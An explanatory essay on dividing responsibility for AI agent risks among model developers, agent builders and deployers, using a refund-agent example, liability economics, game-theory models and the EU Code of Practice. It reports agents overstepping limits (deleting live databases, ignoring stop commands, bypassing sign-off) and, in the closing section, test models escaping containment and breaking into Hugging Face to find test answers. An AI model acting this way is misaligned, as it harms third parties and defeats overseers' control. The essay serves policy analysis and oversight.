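# Who is responsible for the risks of AI agents before release: testing, certification, contracts and regulation

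## AI agents and the companies behind them

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model and software tools to plan and take several steps towards a goal set by a person. A chatbot can tell a customer how to return a broken kettle, while an agent can look up the order, decide whether the customer is owed a refund, pay it and update the records. Developers have made agents for tasks including research, software engineering and customer service, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review by an international group of experts.

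Businesses have taken up AI agents quickly. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,993 companies in mid-2025 and found that 62% were at least experimenting with agents, a figure cited in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The index documents 30 prominent agents, mostly from public information, and 24 of them came out or gained major agentic features in 2024 and 2025.

Most agents have more than one company behind them. One company trains the model, another turns it into an agent, and a third deploys it to its own customers or staff. If the agent then pays the wrong person, each company can blame something another company did. It is also often unclear which company should look for the agent's faults and reduce them before anyone is exposed to them.

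### What an agent consists of

Definitions of an agent vary, but its components are fairly standard. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes them. The model, usually a large language model, chooses the next step. Instructions in ordinary language set the agent's role and limits. Memory holds information from earlier conversations or outside sources. The agent uses tools to read databases, send emails or move money. Controls on what the agent can do include access permissions, guardrails (software filters that check inputs and planned actions) and rules that a person must approve certain steps. Logs record what the agent did.

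In the kettle case, the agent's software passes the customer's message, the instructions and the shop's refund policy to the model. The model outputs a request to use the order-lookup tool. The software runs the lookup and returns the result to the model, which compares the order with the policy and outputs a request for a €40 payment. If that amount is within the limit, the payment tool sends the money. The model only produces text, which the surrounding software turns into a payment.

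Whoever writes that software can therefore set hard limits in it. IMDA advises organisations to prefer such limits to written instructions. A payment tool can reject any payment above €200 regardless of the model's output, whereas the model may not follow a written instruction to stay below €200. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a company founder's live database during an explicit freeze on changes. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes this case among the 695 documented incidents it analyses.

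How much damage an agent can do depends largely on its action-space and its autonomy. The action-space is the set of actions that the agent's tools and permissions allow. An agent that can only read a company's order database has a smaller action-space than one that can also edit it. An agent that operates a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard can do nearly anything a clerk could do on that computer.

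Autonomy is how far an agent decides its own steps without human approval. It depends on the agent's instructions, since a fixed procedure leaves less to decide than an order to use judgement, and on the point at which people get involved. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, gives a four-level scale adapted from the OECD. For example, an agent handling refunds at the first level recommends a decision and a clerk does the rest. At the second level, the agent prepares the payment and sends it once a clerk agrees. At the third, it pays unless a clerk steps in, and at the fourth, it pays with no clerk involved. A company can give an agent a lot of autonomy over a very small action-space, or the reverse.

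### The supply chain

The table sets out who controls what, and who is likely to know what, in the usual arrangement.

| Role | Controls | Usually knows | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer: trains the underlying model | The model's training and built-in safeguards; the documentation that goes with it | The model's general limits and known ways of failing | The tools, data and customers the model will meet |
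| Agent builder: adds instructions, tools and memory | The agent's design, guardrails and default settings | How the components fit together | The model's training; each customer's rules and records |
| Deployer: puts the agent to work under its own authority | Real permissions and data, approval steps, the decision to switch the agent on | Its own rules, customers and tolerance for error | Faults that companies further up the chain have found |
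| User: gives the agent requests | The request | Their own circumstances | The agent's permissions; whether anyone reviews its decisions |
| Third party: feels the effects without a contract with any of the companies | Nothing | Often not even that an agent was involved | Everything above |

Real chains can be longer. IMDA's version separately lists the platforms on which builders assemble agents and the companies that supply tools.

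*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a legal study from Queen Mary University of London, concludes that no single actor has a complete picture of the system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise holds that no one actor can ensure an agent's reliability and security. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the company at the end of the supply chain may not hear of a risk: a supplier may keep what it knows confidential, a supplier may not know it has created a risk, or the risk may come from how several companies' components interact and so appear only once the agent is in use.

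This is legal reasoning, not measurement, but the little that builders publish is consistent with it. Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents they studied, and no information about outside testing for 23. Those figures cover only public documents. A large customer may well see more under a confidentiality agreement, while a small one probably relies on what is public.

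Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that a model developer cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when somebody combines the model with particular tools in a particular setting. They still think the developer should be responsible for some faults. For instance, preventing a model from reproducing sensitive training data works more reliably in the model itself than through a filter that every agent builder has to write separately.

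An agent and its underlying model usually come from different companies. In the index, only the leading AI companies and Chinese developers run their own models, and most of the other agents depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. For nine of the 30 agents, the customer who deploys the agent can choose between model providers, a decision the builder would otherwise make.

One company can also hold several roles. OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT Agent, builds the agent and can see some of how people use it. This makes coordination easier, but failures can still happen. Amazon both built and deployed its Kiro coding agent. When assigned to fix a bug, the agent inherited an engineer's elevated permissions and bypassed the two-person sign-off for changes to live systems. A cloud service in mainland China then went down for about thirteen hours, and the people who lost access had never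 dealt with the agent.

Roles can also blur in the other direction, when a deployer does part of the builder's job. Customers of HubSpot, a business software company, make their own agents by filling in templates and choosing which actions need approval. Staufer and colleagues describe the result as a joint product that neither side fully controls.

Authors use "deployer" for different companies. Reed and colleagues mean the company that adapts a model for a specific use (the agent builder in the table), and they call the organisation that uses the resulting system the "user". In the EU's AI Act, the deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. From here on, "deployer" has the Act's meaning, and "user" means the person making requests of the agent, whether a customer or an employee.

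### Release, deployment and what comes before harm

Release means making a model or an agent available outside the company that made it. Deployment means putting an agent to work in a particular organisation, with real data and permissions. AI companies often say "deploying" when they put a model on the market, but that step is better called release. One release can lead to thousands of deployments, each with slightly different settings. A company that builds an agent for its own staff may deploy it without ever releasing it.

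Much of the risk arises at deployment. Wang and colleagues found that what people can know, see, stop or undo when an agent fails depends on how the deployer has configured it as well as on the model. HubSpot's templates require human approval by default, but agents that start automatically, such as when a record changes, can run in the background without it. Testing before release provides little information about the effects of settings that customers change after release.

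Duties set in advance also differ from liability decided after harm. A duty to test an agent, document its limits or restrict its permissions applies before launch, and a company can breach it even if no one is hurt. Liability determines who must pay after someone is hurt. The prospect of paying may make a company more careful in advance, but a court's ruling comes too late to prevent the harm to the person in the case.

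Leaving much of the safety work until after release is more tolerable for software that only gives advice, because a person can reject a bad recommendation, and this stops many errors. The most autonomous agents act without that review. In one of the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, a coding agent deleted a live database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. In another, an agent began deleting a user's email in bulk and continued despite repeated commands to stop. High autonomy was involved in 242 of the incidents, including cases of harm to people who had never used the agent and cases of irreversible actions. The incidents come from public repositories of reported cases, so they illustrate how agents fail but cannot be used to estimate how often.

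Reed and colleagues argue on similar grounds that supervision after the event becomes an ineffective way to manage risk. This seems right for fast or irreversible actions, but less obviously so for a small overpayment that the company can recover. A human approval step does not always catch errors either, because people who approve a long run of correct decisions tend to stop examining them, a habit known as automation bias.

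Checks before launch can miss faults that appear only in operation, so IMDA recommends introducing agents gradually and monitoring them afterwards. It also asks organisations to judge whether they can tolerate the risk that remains after safeguards. Somebody should accept that risk knowingly, and the deployer can do so only if it knows roughly which problems the developer and the builder left unresolved.

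### A refund agent

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a retailer receives 50,000 refund requests a year, about 137 a day. It deploys an agent that decides each request and pays any refund without a clerk. The retailer buys the agent from a software company for €60,000 a year, and the agent runs on another company's model. The company that made the model is the model developer, the software company is the agent builder, the retailer is the deployer, and the customers who request refunds are the users.

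*Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025), a notice from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes an agent that can process refunds without human intervention. A year later, AWS added more functions of this kind, as the payments news site PYMNTS reported in *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).

The fee works out at €1.20 a request, which limits how much testing the software company can afford to do for this one retailer. IMDA counts payments among the irreversible actions that may need human approval, but reviewing every request at five minutes each would take the retailer's staff about 4,200 hours a year, more than two full-time jobs. The retailer could have a clerk approve only refunds above a certain amount, but it would then depend on the agent for all the smaller ones.

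Here are five things that could go wrong, and who could have noticed each before launch.

1. Customers talk the agent into refunds they are not owed. The model developer could have noticed that its model gives way to persuasion. Anthropic found this when its model Claude ran an office vending machine and granted steep discounts to employees who asked. The software company could have had testers play dishonest customers against the finished agent. Good results in one place may not carry over, however. An improved version of the vending agent did much better in Anthropic's offices, then lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal and gave away a PlayStation 5, as Gardhouse and colleagues recount. The retailer knows which false stories its own customers tell, and could have supplied them for the test.

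2. The agent applies a refund rule that does not exist. The support agent of Cursor, a coding tool, once explained a login fault to customers by citing a one-device policy that the company had never adopted, and some customers reportedly cancelled. The software company could have checked what its agent does when the written policy is silent. Only the retailer could reliably tell a real rule from an invented one, by reading trial conversations. AWS offers customers a way to simulate thousands of interactions before an agent goes live, but someone who knows the policy still has to judge the answers.

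3. The agent pays the same refund twice. The payment system is slow to confirm, the agent treats the silence as a failure, and it sends the money again. The model developer had no chance of seeing this. The software company built the connection and could have tested it with delayed replies. If the delay is peculiar to the retailer's payment system, the fault would have shown up only in a joint trial on that system.

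4. The agent refuses more claims from people who write poor English. Each refusal looks reasonable by itself, so reading individual conversations would not reveal the pattern. The model developer could have looked for the tendency in general. The software company could have submitted pairs of identical claims, one in fluent English and one not, and compared the decisions. The retailer could have run the agent on its past claims and set the results beside those of its clerks.

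5. The agent gives away a private address. A customer asks about a refund on a gift, and the agent replies with the recipient's new address, which it found elsewhere in the customer database. The recipient has no contract with any of the companies and could not have checked anything. The software company could have noticed that its agent asked for access to the whole database when a single order would do, and the retailer could have noticed the same when it granted the access. Neither needed to run a test, since the fault was visible in the list of permissions.

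## Principles for dividing responsibility

More than one company could have noticed most of the faults in the refund agent. Lawyers and economists have four main tests for deciding which company should have acted, and the tests can give different answers. The least-cost avoider test assigns the duty to the company that can prevent the harm most cheaply. A test of knowledge and control assigns it to the company that both understands the risk and can do something about it. A third test assigns it to the company that profits from the activity, and a fourth to a company with enough money to compensate the people harmed.

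### The Hand formula and the least-cost avoider

In January 1944 a barge called the Anna C broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The employee who should have been minding it had gone ashore the day before. The American judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless. He reasoned that the duty to take a precaution depends on the probability of the accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden, or cost, of the precaution (B). A precaution is due when

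B < P × L

A company is careless when it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected loss, but not when the precaution costs more, even if harm follows.

The retailer with 50,000 refund requests a year illustrates these quantities. If customers talk its agent into an undeserved €40 refund on 1.5% of requests, it loses €30,000 a year. A rare fault with a 3% chance of making the agent pay out €1 million by mistake has the same expected loss. Suppose 1,000 retailers use agents built on the same model, and each precaution in the table removes all of the loss it targets.

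| Risk | Precaution | Who acts | Cost per retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive customers | Retrain the model once, for €2 million | Model developer | €2,000 |
| Persuasive customers | Add a separate filter to each agent | Each deployer | €10,000 |
| One huge mistaken payment | Set a payment limit | Each deployer | €1,000 |
| One huge mistaken payment | Learn each retailer's prices and rules, then set the limit | Model developer | €20,000 |

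All four precautions cost less than €30,000, so deciding who should act requires the least-cost avoider test as well as Hand's formula. The developer should deal with persuasive customers, because that costs €8 million less than separate filters for the 1,000 retailers. Each retailer should set its own payment limit, because it already knows what a normal refund looks like.

The result for persuasive customers depends on how many retailers share the model, because separate filters are cheaper than retraining when there are fewer than 200 retailers. The least-cost avoider can therefore change as retailers adopt or drop the model, which makes the test an awkward basis for a fixed legal duty.

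Where the duty falls matters because the retailers are unlikely to pay the developer to retrain the model. No single retailer would spend €2 million to avoid a €30,000 loss, and each would benefit from the retraining whether or not it contributed. A duty on the developer avoids this problem, though the retailers probably still pay for the retraining through a price that is €2,000 higher.

These ideas come from the economic literature on accidents, which Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* traces to Calabresi, Brown and other writers of the 1970s. Applying them to agents is harder than the example suggests, because nobody has good figures for P and L. Reed and colleagues call the design of safeguards for autonomous AI "largely a matter of informed guesswork". The least-cost avoider test needs somewhat less information than Hand's formula, because if two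 precautions would prevent the same harm, a regulator can compare their costs without knowing how likely the harm is. But a model-level fix and a deployer's filter seldom prevent exactly the same harm.

### Knowledge and control

It seems unfair to blame a company for a risk it could not have known about or could not reduce. Reed and colleagues take up an argument by the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor that a responsible party needs both knowledge and control. In an agent's supply chain, one company often has the knowledge and another has the control. For example, the developer may know that its model gives in to persistent customers but be unable to change the payment limit, which is set by a retailer that may not know about the weakness.

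Sometimes the remedy is for the party with the knowledge to share it with the party that has control. A developer can warn retailers about persistent customers, for example, and a warning costs little. It is much harder for retailers to pass their knowledge to the developer. The €20,000 in the table is mostly the cost of learning one retailer's business, and the developer would have to spend it 1,000 times.

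Making responsibility depend on what a company knew gives companies a reason to avoid finding out. A company that monitors its agent closely produces a record of everything it could have acted on, while one that barely looks can plead ignorance. Reed and colleagues expect regulated companies to prefer ignorance when the knowledge would come too late to prevent harm but early enough to establish responsibility. A regulator can reduce this incentive by judging companies on what they could have found out at reasonable cost. This standard again applies Hand's formula, with investigation as the precaution.

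Some faults are unknown to everyone involved, such as the refund that the agent pays twice. The slow payment system works as its supplier intended, and it is sensible to build an agent that tries again after a failure. Reed and colleagues describe such failures as the result of individually reasonable choices, with no company fully to blame.

Gardhouse and colleagues call this scattering of knowledge, control and responsibility the many-hands problem. They consider tool suppliers the hardest case, because an agent's capabilities and risks depend heavily on its tools, yet the suppliers usually fall outside the roles that carry duties under the EU's AI Act. The supplier of the payment system in the refund case might be in this position.

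The problem of many hands can also arise across separate supply chains. Reed and colleagues give an example from finance, in which competing firms use agents built on similar models and the agents converge on the same strategy without collusion. The market then moves sharply, although each firm's agent looked fine by itself. No deployer could have found this risk by testing its own agent, but a developer or regulator that sees many deployments has a better chance.

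Neither the least-cost avoider test nor the test of knowledge and control works well until somebody has found the risk. It therefore makes sense to assign one company to look for faults that come from combining components. For the double refund, the agent builder seems the natural choice.

### Benefit and ability to pay

Charging whoever benefits from an activity for the harm it causes can influence how much of it they do, as well as how carefully they do it. The economist Steven Shavell (2005) shows that people who expect to pay for all the harm they cause will take up a risky activity only when their benefit exceeds the expected harm. A retailer, for example, decides whether its agent handles 50,000 requests or only the 5,000 simplest. If somebody else pays for the agent's mistakes, the retailer has little reason to limit its use.

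However, benefit is a poor guide to which company should act, because all of them benefit. The developer earns fees for its model, the agent builder collects €60,000 a year, and the retailer saves on clerks. Asking who benefits is more useful for spotting where a company's interests conflict with other people's. The retailer loses money when the agent pays refunds that customers are not owed, so it already has a reason to fix that fault. But it keeps the money when the agent wrongly refuses claims from people who write poor English. A duty to check for wrongful refusals is therefore more necessary than a duty to check for overpayment, even if both checks cost the retailer the same amount.

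Ability to pay matters because a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose the agent builder has €300,000 in assets, and there is a 2% chance that its agent will cause €3 million of harm. The expected harm is €60,000, so a precaution that would remove the risk for €20,000 is worth taking. But the builder can lose at most €300,000, so its own expected loss is only €6,000 and it saves money by skipping the precaution.

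Economists call a company judgment-proof if its assets are smaller than the harm it could cause. Shavell finds that people in this position take too little care and engage in risky activities too often. His model concerns individuals, though he expects many of its conclusions to apply to firms. A contract that caps what a company has to pay can weaken its incentives in a similar way. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out that a low chance of getting caught can do the same. Detection is a problem with AI agents because a person harmed by one may never learn that an agent was involved.

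One remedy is to require a minimum level of assets from any company entering the business, though this would also shut out careful small companies. Insurance is another, but a company with few assets has little reason to buy it. *The judgment proof problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone who could cause $100,000 of harm but would bear only $30,000 of it without insurance. For this person, 70% of the premium for full cover would go towards losses they would never have paid. Even those who buy insurance may become less careful if the insurer cannot observe their precautions.

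A third possibility is to hold a richer company in the chain responsible for what a poorer one does. A developer that had to pay for builders' mistakes would probably screen the builders it sells to and charge the risky ones more. Holding the richer company responsible makes compensation more certain, but that company can improve safety only as far as it can observe and influence the poorer one. A developer selling access to a model through an automated sign-up page may know almost nothing about the agents that run on it.

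### When both sides must take care

For many risks, the best result requires more than one company to take precautions. Suppose that retraining the model, still at €2,000 per retailer, stops only half of the €30,000 that persuasive customers take. The retailer can prevent another €12,000 in losses by paying a clerk €8,000 a year to review suspicious claims. With both precautions, the total cost is €13,000, made up of €10,000 for the precautions and €3,000 in remaining losses. The total is €17,000 with retraining alone and €26,000 with the clerk alone.

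Charging either side for all the losses removes the other side's reason to be careful. If the developer has to reimburse every wrongly paid refund, it will retrain the model, but the retailer will not pay for the clerk, because the €12,000 saved would go to the developer. If the retailer bears all the losses, it will pay for the clerk, but the developer gains nothing by retraining.

Splitting the losses equally does not solve the problem. The developer would still retrain, spending €2,000 to save €7,500. The retailer would not pay for the clerk, who would cost it €8,000 and save it only €6,000. An equal split encourages only precautions that cost less than half of the loss they prevent.

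A better arrangement makes payment depend on whether each side took the precautions it should have. If the developer pays only when it fails to retrain, it will retrain. The retailer then bears the remaining €15,000 and has good reason to spend €8,000 to reduce it to €3,000. This works only if a court or regulator can tell afterwards who took which precautions, so it requires clear duties set in advance and good records.

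Hand divided the losses in the barge case similarly. A deckhand from the tug Carroll and an employee of the Grace Line, which had hired the tug, had checked the ropes on the Anna C before the barges drifted away. Hand made their employers pay for the hole in the barge. He split the loss from the sinking equally among those two companies and the barge's owner, because nearby tugs could have kept the barge afloat with their pumps if anyone on board had noticed the leak. He also held that the owner should have allowed for carelessness by others in such a busy harbour.

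A retailer should likewise allow for some mistakes by the builder and the developer, because it knows that suppliers miss things. But if retraining stops every persuasive customer, a €10,000 filter against them would prevent nothing, and the retailer has no duty to buy it. The retailer needs some evidence of what its suppliers have done to judge which of its own precautions are worth paying for.

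### Two formal models

The examples so far treat each company's options as fixed, but companies also respond to one another. A developer may do less if it expects the agent builder to make up the difference. Three computer scientists have studied this using game theory, which analyses situations where each party's best choice depends on what the others do.

*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models a "generalist" that creates a general-purpose technology and a "specialist" that adapts it for a particular use. For agents, these are roughly the model developer and the agent builder. They first bargain over how to share the revenue. The developer then pays to raise the technology's performance to some level, and the builder decides whether to pay to raise it further. Better performance brings in more revenue. In one example, the developer reaches a performance of 21 and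 the builder raises it to 25. Revenue is also 25, and with an 80:20 split the developer receives 20 and the builder 5.

A developer with all the bargaining power may still choose to share the revenue, because the builder will not invest without a reward. For example, if improvements cost the developer twice as much as they cost the builder, the developer does best by keeping two-thirds. When the technology has many possible uses, some builders improve it before selling it (contributors), some sell it as it is (free-riders), and some stay out (abstainers). Free-riders are worrying when they build agents, because the retailer may assume that somebody has adapted the AI model to refunds when nobody has. The 2023 model covers only performance, though, and leaves out regulation and harm to outsiders.

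Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, add safety and a regulator. The regulator moves first and sets a minimum safety level for the developer, the builder or both. The two companies then bargain over revenue, and the developer invests before the builder does. In the simplest version the technology has no quality except safety. If the developer brings it to level β₀ and the builder raises it to β₁, their profits are

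Developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Builder: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here δ is the developer's share of the revenue, r is the revenue that each unit of safety brings in, and c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each company. Because costs depend on the square of the improvement, each further step is more expensive than the one before. The table shows the results for an equal split of revenue, with r, c₀ and c₁ all equal to 1.

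| Minimum safety level | Level the developer reaches | Final level | Developer's profit | Builder's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the builder | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 for the builder | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 for the developer and 1.00 for the builder | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

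A minimum of 0.40 for the builder makes the product less safe than having no rule. Without a rule, if the developer did nothing, the builder would stop at 0.25 and the developer's profit would drop to about 0.13. With the rule, the builder has to reach 0.40 regardless, so the developer can stop spending on safety and still collect half the revenue. Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring, and they prove that in this version of the game some minimum just below the unregulated level will cause it whenever both companies receive part of the revenue.

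Only weak rules have this effect. In the example, a minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, one between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety, and one above 0.50 improves it, unless the minimum is so high that the companies abandon the product. The harmful range is wider when the developer has more bargaining power, starting at about 0.30 if the developer takes 80% of the revenue. Even a rule strong enough to improve safety can eliminate the builder's profit, as in the third row.

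Minimum levels for both companies can leave each of them better off than no regulation, as the last row shows. An informal promise would not achieve this. Once the developer had invested 0.50, the builder would earn 0.31 by stopping at 0.75 but only 0.25 by going on to 1.00. The developer would foresee this and invest less. Regulation makes the promise credible, which may be part of why some companies ask for it. An enforceable contract might do the same, as long as the companies can measure safety well enough to prove a breach.

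Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 games in which the technology has both performance and safety, varying the minimum levels and the revenue split. Regulation again backfired when the builder's minimum was slightly below the unregulated level and the developer faced little or no regulation. Combined profit was highest when the minimum was 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the builder.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Revenue rises with safety, so customers must be able to recognise a safer product and be willing to pay for it. Both companies know each other's costs and always comply. The builder can make up for any safety work the developer skips, which is doubtful for a weakness deep inside the model. There is no separate deployer, and harm to third parties does not affect either company's profits.

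The most important assumption is that safety brings in revenue. If customers paid nothing for it, neither company in the simple model would invest in safety, so a rule would have no investment to reduce. A rule therefore risks backfiring mainly for faults that customers notice, such as mistaken refunds. The risk is smaller for the leaked address, because the person harmed did not choose the product. The model gives a good reason to be wary of weak rules aimed only at builders, but it cannot predict how large the effect would be for real companies.

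### Developers, deployers or both

One principle is to hold developers mainly responsible. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), part of a report by the US agency NTIA, summarises public comments on who should answer for AI systems. The case for developers is that they make the critical early decisions and have information that nobody else has. One fix by a developer can also protect every customer, as in the retraining example. Norhashim's *AI Governance Roundtable #1* reports a discussion in Singapore where participants from industry, government and academia noted that developers are often best placed to make changes after a systemic failure.

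The participants in Singapore also discussed whether a developer is more like a supplier of raw materials or a manufacturer of components. A steel mill is not usually responsible for the design of a car, but a brake manufacturer may well be responsible for faulty brakes. A developer is more like the brake manufacturer the more its design choices shape the finished product and the less outsiders can find out about those choices. A company that sells a closed model trained to use tools seems closer to the brake manufacturer. The comparison is weaker for an openly released model that others can inspect and alter.

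The main objection to holding developers responsible for every use is that they cannot foresee them all. Developers might respond by forbidding many harmless uses or refusing to sell to small builders. Retailers would also have less reason to set a €1,000 payment limit. Laufer and colleagues warn that requirements on developers alone could give a "free pass" to companies that use the technology in risky ways.

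One principle is to hold deployers mainly responsible. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, told NTIA that regulators should concentrate on the operators of algorithms because operators "make the most important decisions about how their algorithms impact society". A retailer that deploys an agent, for example, chooses its permissions, its payment limit and whether to use it at all. The retailer is also easy to find, since a customer who does not get a refund knows which shop to complain to but has probably never heard of the agent builder.

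But a deployer can make those decisions well only if it understands what it has bought. Reed and colleagues object that companies using AI become liable for "risks they cannot understand or control". A deployer could in theory demand the missing information in its contract, but suppliers want to keep it confidential, and the deployer may not know what to request. Gardhouse and colleagues add that software companies in the United States have sometimes shifted risk management onto their users, which works badly when users lack practical control.

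Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, propose dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution to the risk, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The organisation that uses the agent would remain primarily responsible because it controls the setting in which the agent acts. Commenters quoted by NTIA also wanted responsibility to depend on each party's role in the supply chain. NTIA concluded that developers should tell deployers the intended uses, and deployers should report back what actually happened.

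OpenAI made a similar argument in 2023 in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues. The paper describes a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The model developer could have made the model more reliable, the agent builder (the paper's "system deployer") could have required approval for purchases, the user could have refused to let the agent spend money, and even the airline could have asked for a human's consent. Because each party can blame the others, Shavit and colleagues want agreed baseline practices for all of them, so that others can tell afterwards who fell short. They offer no firm view on how to divide the responsibility, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in the answer.

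Sharing responsibility fits the numerical examples best, because the developer can take the cheapest precaution against one risk and the retailer against another. It also avoids the rules most likely to backfire in the formal model. But "contribution" is hard to measure when a fault comes from several components, and saying that everyone is responsible does not solve the many-hands problem. To be useful, sharing has to give each party specific duties, such as retraining for the developer, a test with delayed payments for the builder and a payment limit for the retailer.

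Even a good list will have gaps, so Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. Under the approach of Reed and colleagues, this would usually be the deployer. The person whose address the refund agent gave away could then hold the retailer accountable without having to work out which company caused the leak. The retailer would have to take up the builder's share of the blame with the builder.

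## What the model developer assesses before release

The model developer has the first chance to find faults, because outsiders need its permission to test a model before release. The largest developers describe their assessments in frontier safety frameworks, which are company policies that set out which dangers the developer tests for, how much risk it accepts and who makes the final decision.

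The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) sets out a common procedure for these assessments. Developers of the most capable models can sign it voluntarily, and following it helps them show they comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought the chapter might also influence expectations outside Europe.

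### The procedure in the Code of Practice

A developer starts by identifying risks. The Code specifies four that every signatory has to consider:

- help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a model
- help with cyber attacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

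The developer must also look for other risks on a similar scale, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios of how each harm could happen.

The refund agent's five faults are too small for this list, because the Code deals with risks to society as a whole. A tendency to give in to persuasive customers might cost 1,000 retailers a total of €30 million a year, but that is a commercial loss spread over many shops. A developer may well test for it because its customers will complain, but signing the Code probably does not oblige it to, so many ordinary agent faults are left to the developer's judgement or to companies further down the chain.

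The developer then tests the model. A test without tools shows little about what an agent could do, so the Code requires testers to give the model tools and surrounding software like those it will have in use, and to seriously try to bring out its full abilities. For the same reason, developers often test dangerous abilities without the usual safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outside testers in cybersecurity and biology tried its models with and without safeguards. Some testers also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, for signs that it was underperforming on purpose.

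The Code requires developers to involve outside evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full procedure, or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and cannot find any.

The developer then estimates how likely each harm is and how severe it would be, in numbers, scores or words. It compares the risk with a limit it has set for itself, rather than with the cost of a precaution, as in Hand's formula.

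This comparison has to include a safety margin. Suppose a developer decides that a model needs extra safeguards if it can complete more than 50% of a set of realistic cyber attacks, and its testers measure 42%. With earlier models, outsiders raised the score by about 10 percentage points within months by writing better software around the model. The developer should therefore treat the score as 52% and add the safeguards. The margin also has to allow for safeguards that fail or that people bypass. The Code does not specify how large the margin must be, so a developer that allowed only 5 points could release the same model without the extra safeguards.

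If the risk is too high, the developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or sell access only to customers it has vetted. It then repeats the assessment. The developer may go ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable. Otherwise, it has to restrict, withhold or withdraw the model.

The developer explains its decision to release the model in a Model Report, which covers the tests, the outside evaluators' findings, the safeguards and the reasons for going ahead. The report must also state the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. The developer sends the report to the EU's AI Office by release, or up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim version first. It has to publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce large-scale risks. A software company choosing a model for its refund agent may therefore never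 see the report, which is the most thorough account of the model's faults.

The developer judges its own product at every stage of this assessment. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the policy OpenAI adopted in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

### A system card beside the Code

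Outsiders usually see a system card, a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, contributed to OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 Sol, dated 9 July 2026. Apollo's *Scheming research* lists the behaviours it assessed as strategic deception, sabotage and scheming (covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend). Apollo compared the model with other recent OpenAI models and with pre-release versions.

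Those tests belong under loss of control, the second of the Code's four risks. On cyber attacks, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol can increasingly sustain long, multi-step operations. For weapons, OpenAI has used a method that suits agents fairly well. It explained in 2025 that, before releasing ChatGPT Agent, it had asked biology specialists to work through their own scenarios from start to finish and score how much the agent would help a novice. OpenAI's examples of outside tests for GPT-5 included deception, laboratory planning and cyber attacks but not manipulation.

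Outside testing at OpenAI has covered at least three of the Code's four risks, but Apollo and AISI could test only the models and situations that OpenAI showed them. Within days of the card's date, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took part in a break-in at another company.

### Harm during testing

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full capabilities, and it meant to keep them off the internet. The models reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

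The agents took some private data and obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal systems. OpenAI (2026) said in an update to its first statement that the agents also entered four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

The table combines OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

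| Date in 2026 | Who knew what |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet, both against the rules |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the evaluation can continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI's security team opens an incident; it later repairs the system and evaluations resume |
| 10–12 July | Agents obtain Hugging Face credentials and break into its systems |
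| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in and says it has told the police, without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own models to the break-in |
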